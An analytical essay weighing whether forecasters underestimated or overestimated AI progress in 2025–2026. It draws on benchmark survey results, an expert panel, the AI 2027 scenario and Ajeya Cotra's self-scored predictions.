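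Some forecasters improved with practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

### The AI 2025 survey's five benchmarks

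The survey's results are more even. The gain ratios below use the best score listed before o3 as their baseline, and the last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the result.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Gain ratio | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 0.78 | 87.0% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 1.02 | 76.5% |
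| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.06 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 1.35 | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 | 1.74 | 70.0% |

RE-Bench isn't scored in percent, so its error can't be averaged with the others. The mean error on the other four benchmarks is +6.6 points, meaning forecasts were too low on average. With so few benchmarks and such varied errors, that mean is only about one standard error from zero, so it is weak evidence of bias.

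The average also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified (0.55) and the underestimate on OSWorld (0.57) nearly cancel, and FrontierMath adds almost nothing. Whether the survey's respondents underestimated progress on average therefore depends almost entirely on their error of 1.03 on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems.

Some of the Cybench error probably came from an outdated starting score. Respondents who started from the listed 35% and answered 62% expected a rise of 27 points. A US government institute had already measured 45%, and the same rise from there would have given 72%, halving the error. An equal rise in log-odds would have given 71%. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the starting score was o3's generous 71.7%, which may have pushed forecasts up.

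Respondents also made mistakes. According to Epoch AI, many who explained their answers described Cybench as hard without extending the trend in its scores, and also expected companies not to publicize good results. The final score is slightly uncertain because Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, so the result would be 80% if the missing task counted as a failure. AI 2027's forecast of 85% for early 2026 was much closer to the final score than the survey's median was.

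Respondents' 80% ranges suggest that they judged their own uncertainty well. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 valid ranges (81%) contained the result. The share was 87% even on SWE-bench Verified, the survey's one clear overestimate. It was only 76.5% on FrontierMath, although the median forecast was almost exact. That is probably because many people who answered before o3 gave ranges that ended too low.

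These shares rest on only five outcomes, no matter how many people gave ranges. All 146 ranges for SWE-bench Verified were judged against the same score, and one more strong model in December would have changed the result for most of them at once. Epoch AI may also have calculated the OSWorld share from the original score of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%.

### The expert panel's forecasts

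The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose time horizon forecasts for 2026 were also too low, has a much more one-sided record. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

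The miss looks more dramatic than it was because the problem set was very small. A reader commented that it had 15 problems, and that each of the four leading models had solved one when the panel answered. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was off by three. The four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by at least one model.

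Later scores make it hard to attribute the miss to a lucky run. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a set of 15. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sat on the panel, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of every group on the panel.

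The panel's FrontierMath forecasts were also too low. Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, again more than most members, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems in June 2026, which probably accounts for part of the 94%, since the correction raised GPT-5.2's score by 26 points. But the 40% score was on the uncorrected benchmark, so the best score had passed Todd's forecast a year early even without the correction.

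Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. These are famous open problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, such an early date suggests that 60% was too low, although the outcome alone wouldn't make the forecast wrong. The miss is clearer in a December 2024 survey, which Todd also cites, where more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

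Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most cautious groups, followed by AI experts. He thinks it was mostly only the leaders of AI companies who expected too much. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. Dario Amodei's forecast of 90% on SWE-bench Verified fits this rule, since he expected that score in a year and it took about 17 months. However, Todd chose which forecasts to score, and his essay argues that nearly everyone was too cautious.

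### What AI 2027's 65% measures

The best-known figure for overestimation is the AI Futures Project's estimate that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027. The group gave each of 15 numerical predictions a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It averaged the paces within categories, then combined the categories, and got between 58% and 66% depending on the method.

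Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. This is a higher result than weighting by category gives, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers to weight by category. It considers computing power less informative than the other measures because it is mostly uncertain about how capable an AI system a given amount of computing power will produce. That reason is sensible, and weighting by category made the group's own scenario look less accurate.

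Most of the inputs to both versions aren't benchmark scores, so neither version shows how accurate benchmark forecasts were. For example, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than in the scenario. The group also found that AI was speeding up AI companies' software research by less than the scenario had predicted, mainly, it said, because it had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025.

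The pace is also measured against a scenario that was faster than its authors' median forecasts. The group calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's rate, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, so progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace was roughly what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected.

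The 65% figure shows that AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, which readers who took it as a central forecast needed to know. But the figure is poor evidence that the scenario's writers were biased towards overestimating progress.

### Cotra's scorecards for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra's record is better evidence of real overestimation, because she published it herself and it covers her median forecasts. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark in the AI 2025 survey. She still came third, so her errors can't have been large compared with the other respondents'.

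Her verdict on OSWorld may depend on which result she used. If her forecast was between the original 66.3% and the corrected 72.6%, scoring it against the original figure would have made an underestimate look like an overestimate. Correcting this could remove OSWorld from her list, but it wouldn't change the general picture, which also includes SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

Cotra greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. As she pointed out, this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. The survey's median forecast was similar, at $16 billion. Some of the error came from an outdated starting value, since revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion.

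Cotra made ten predictions about particular tasks for 2026, in addition to the time horizon forecast that soon looked too low. She chose five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five with about a 20% chance. In August she concluded on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

By then, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Claude Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. Cotra thought AI could probably also produce a simple visual novel. She counted one of the harder tasks, writing a paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal, as met in spirit, because AI had found the proofs but might not be able to write them up well. AI was far from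 being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

That makes four out of ten on a generous count. Cotra's probabilities implied five by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if the successes came at an even rate. Four instead of three matches her estimate of 30–50%, but the match depends on a single doubtful case. She added that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

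### When errors cancel and when they don't

Forecasts can all be poor even when their average error is near zero. If someone is 20 points too high on one benchmark and 20 points too low on another, the errors average to zero, but both forecasts would mislead anyone who used them. In the AI 2025 survey, the mean absolute error on the four percentage benchmarks was 10.1 points. Including the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified lowers the mean underestimate from about 11 points to 6.6, but it doesn't make the Cybench forecast any more accurate.

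One group's overestimate also doesn't correct another group's underestimate. The survey's respondents mostly expected human-level AI soon, while the expert panel's median members expected far less progress. If company leaders' forecasts are somewhat too high and superforecasters' are far too low, an average of the two may be accurate, but only if the reader knows how to weight them.

Counting forecasts exaggerates the number of independent errors. The four high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified mostly failed to anticipate the same period of slow progress in 2025, so they are closer to one overestimate than four. The underestimates by experts, superforecasters and the public of the time horizon for the end of 2026 also concern a single event.

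The length of the forecast also matters, because a large miss over several years is better evidence of a wrong view of the trend than a miss over a few months. Short forecasts can be too high or too low simply because of bad timing. AI 2027 predicted scores for mid-2025 only five months ahead, so a gap of a few months between strong models could spoil the forecast. Such gaps tend to even out over the two or three years covered by the 2022 tournament, while the effect of a wrong growth rate builds up.

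A benchmark's starting score also affects which errors are possible. A forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro could be at most 14 points too high but up to 86 points too low. Researchers usually write forecasting questions about new benchmarks on which AI still does badly, so large errors in points will more often be underestimates, even from unbiased forecasters. Todd made a related mistake in his early forecasts by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

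Selection bias is the hardest problem to correct, because people can find examples of whichever kind of miss they look for. The known cases include overestimates on SWE-bench Verified and the ARC Prize, and underestimates on FrontierMath and the Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody has a full list of the benchmark forecasts made since 2024, so counting the known misses can't establish how common each kind is. Sets of questions fixed beforehand are much more useful, and they contain more underestimates than overestimates. All four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament's report were higher than forecast, and the AI 2025 survey had two clear underestimates, one clear overestimate and two medians that were nearly exact.

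### A lasting bias, or errors that follow the last surprise?

The evidence for a lasting tendency to underestimate is strongest for the panels of experts and superforecasters. They underestimated benchmark scores in 2022 and again in 2025 and 2026, despite having several years to learn from the earlier results. The overestimates in this period mostly come from other sources, such as the survey's respondents, AI 2027 and small groups of traders.

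Among people who follow AI closely, the tendency to underestimate progress may have faded by 2025. The range coverage of 81% supports this, and so does a comparison within the survey. Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so they should have scored better than the others if respondents in general were still too cautious, and worse if respondents were too bullish. They scored slightly worse, averaging −0.014 against +0.059 for the others, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

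The results of the AI Futures Project's staff show that a general tendency to expect faster progress does little to improve forecasts. According to the project, the staff who shared their forecasts did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median respondent expected. But three of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

But 2025 may have been a year that happened to suit these forecasters. If their bias had gone for good, their 2026 forecasts should have missed in both directions, but so far they have mostly been too low. Todd says his own forecasts were low because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

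This suggests another explanation: forecasters may give too much weight to their most recent surprise. After o3's jump, the survey's respondents overestimated FrontierMath scores by about 10 points. After slower progress in 2025, traders underestimated scores on the same benchmark. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, then found by April 2026 that agentic coding was improving faster than it had expected.

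The explanation is too easy to apply, because some surprise precedes almost every forecast and nearly any error can look like a reaction to one. It also fails in important cases. Cotra's forecasts for 2025, made before o3 appeared, were too high, and her time horizon forecast for 2026 was too low even though she had set it slightly above the trend. Survey respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified and underestimated Cybench in the same survey, so a general mood can't explain both errors. The expert panel stayed too cautious after repeated fast rises, which looks much more like a lasting bias than an overreaction.

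The evidence doesn't yet show whether close followers of AI have a small lasting bias or make errors that swing back and forth. The AI Futures Project's latest change of view shows how large the swings can be. In August 2026, even its most bullish model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. Lifland and colleagues then drew that 1.7 figure from METR's November report. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If forecasters like these do overreact to surprises, that date will be too early.
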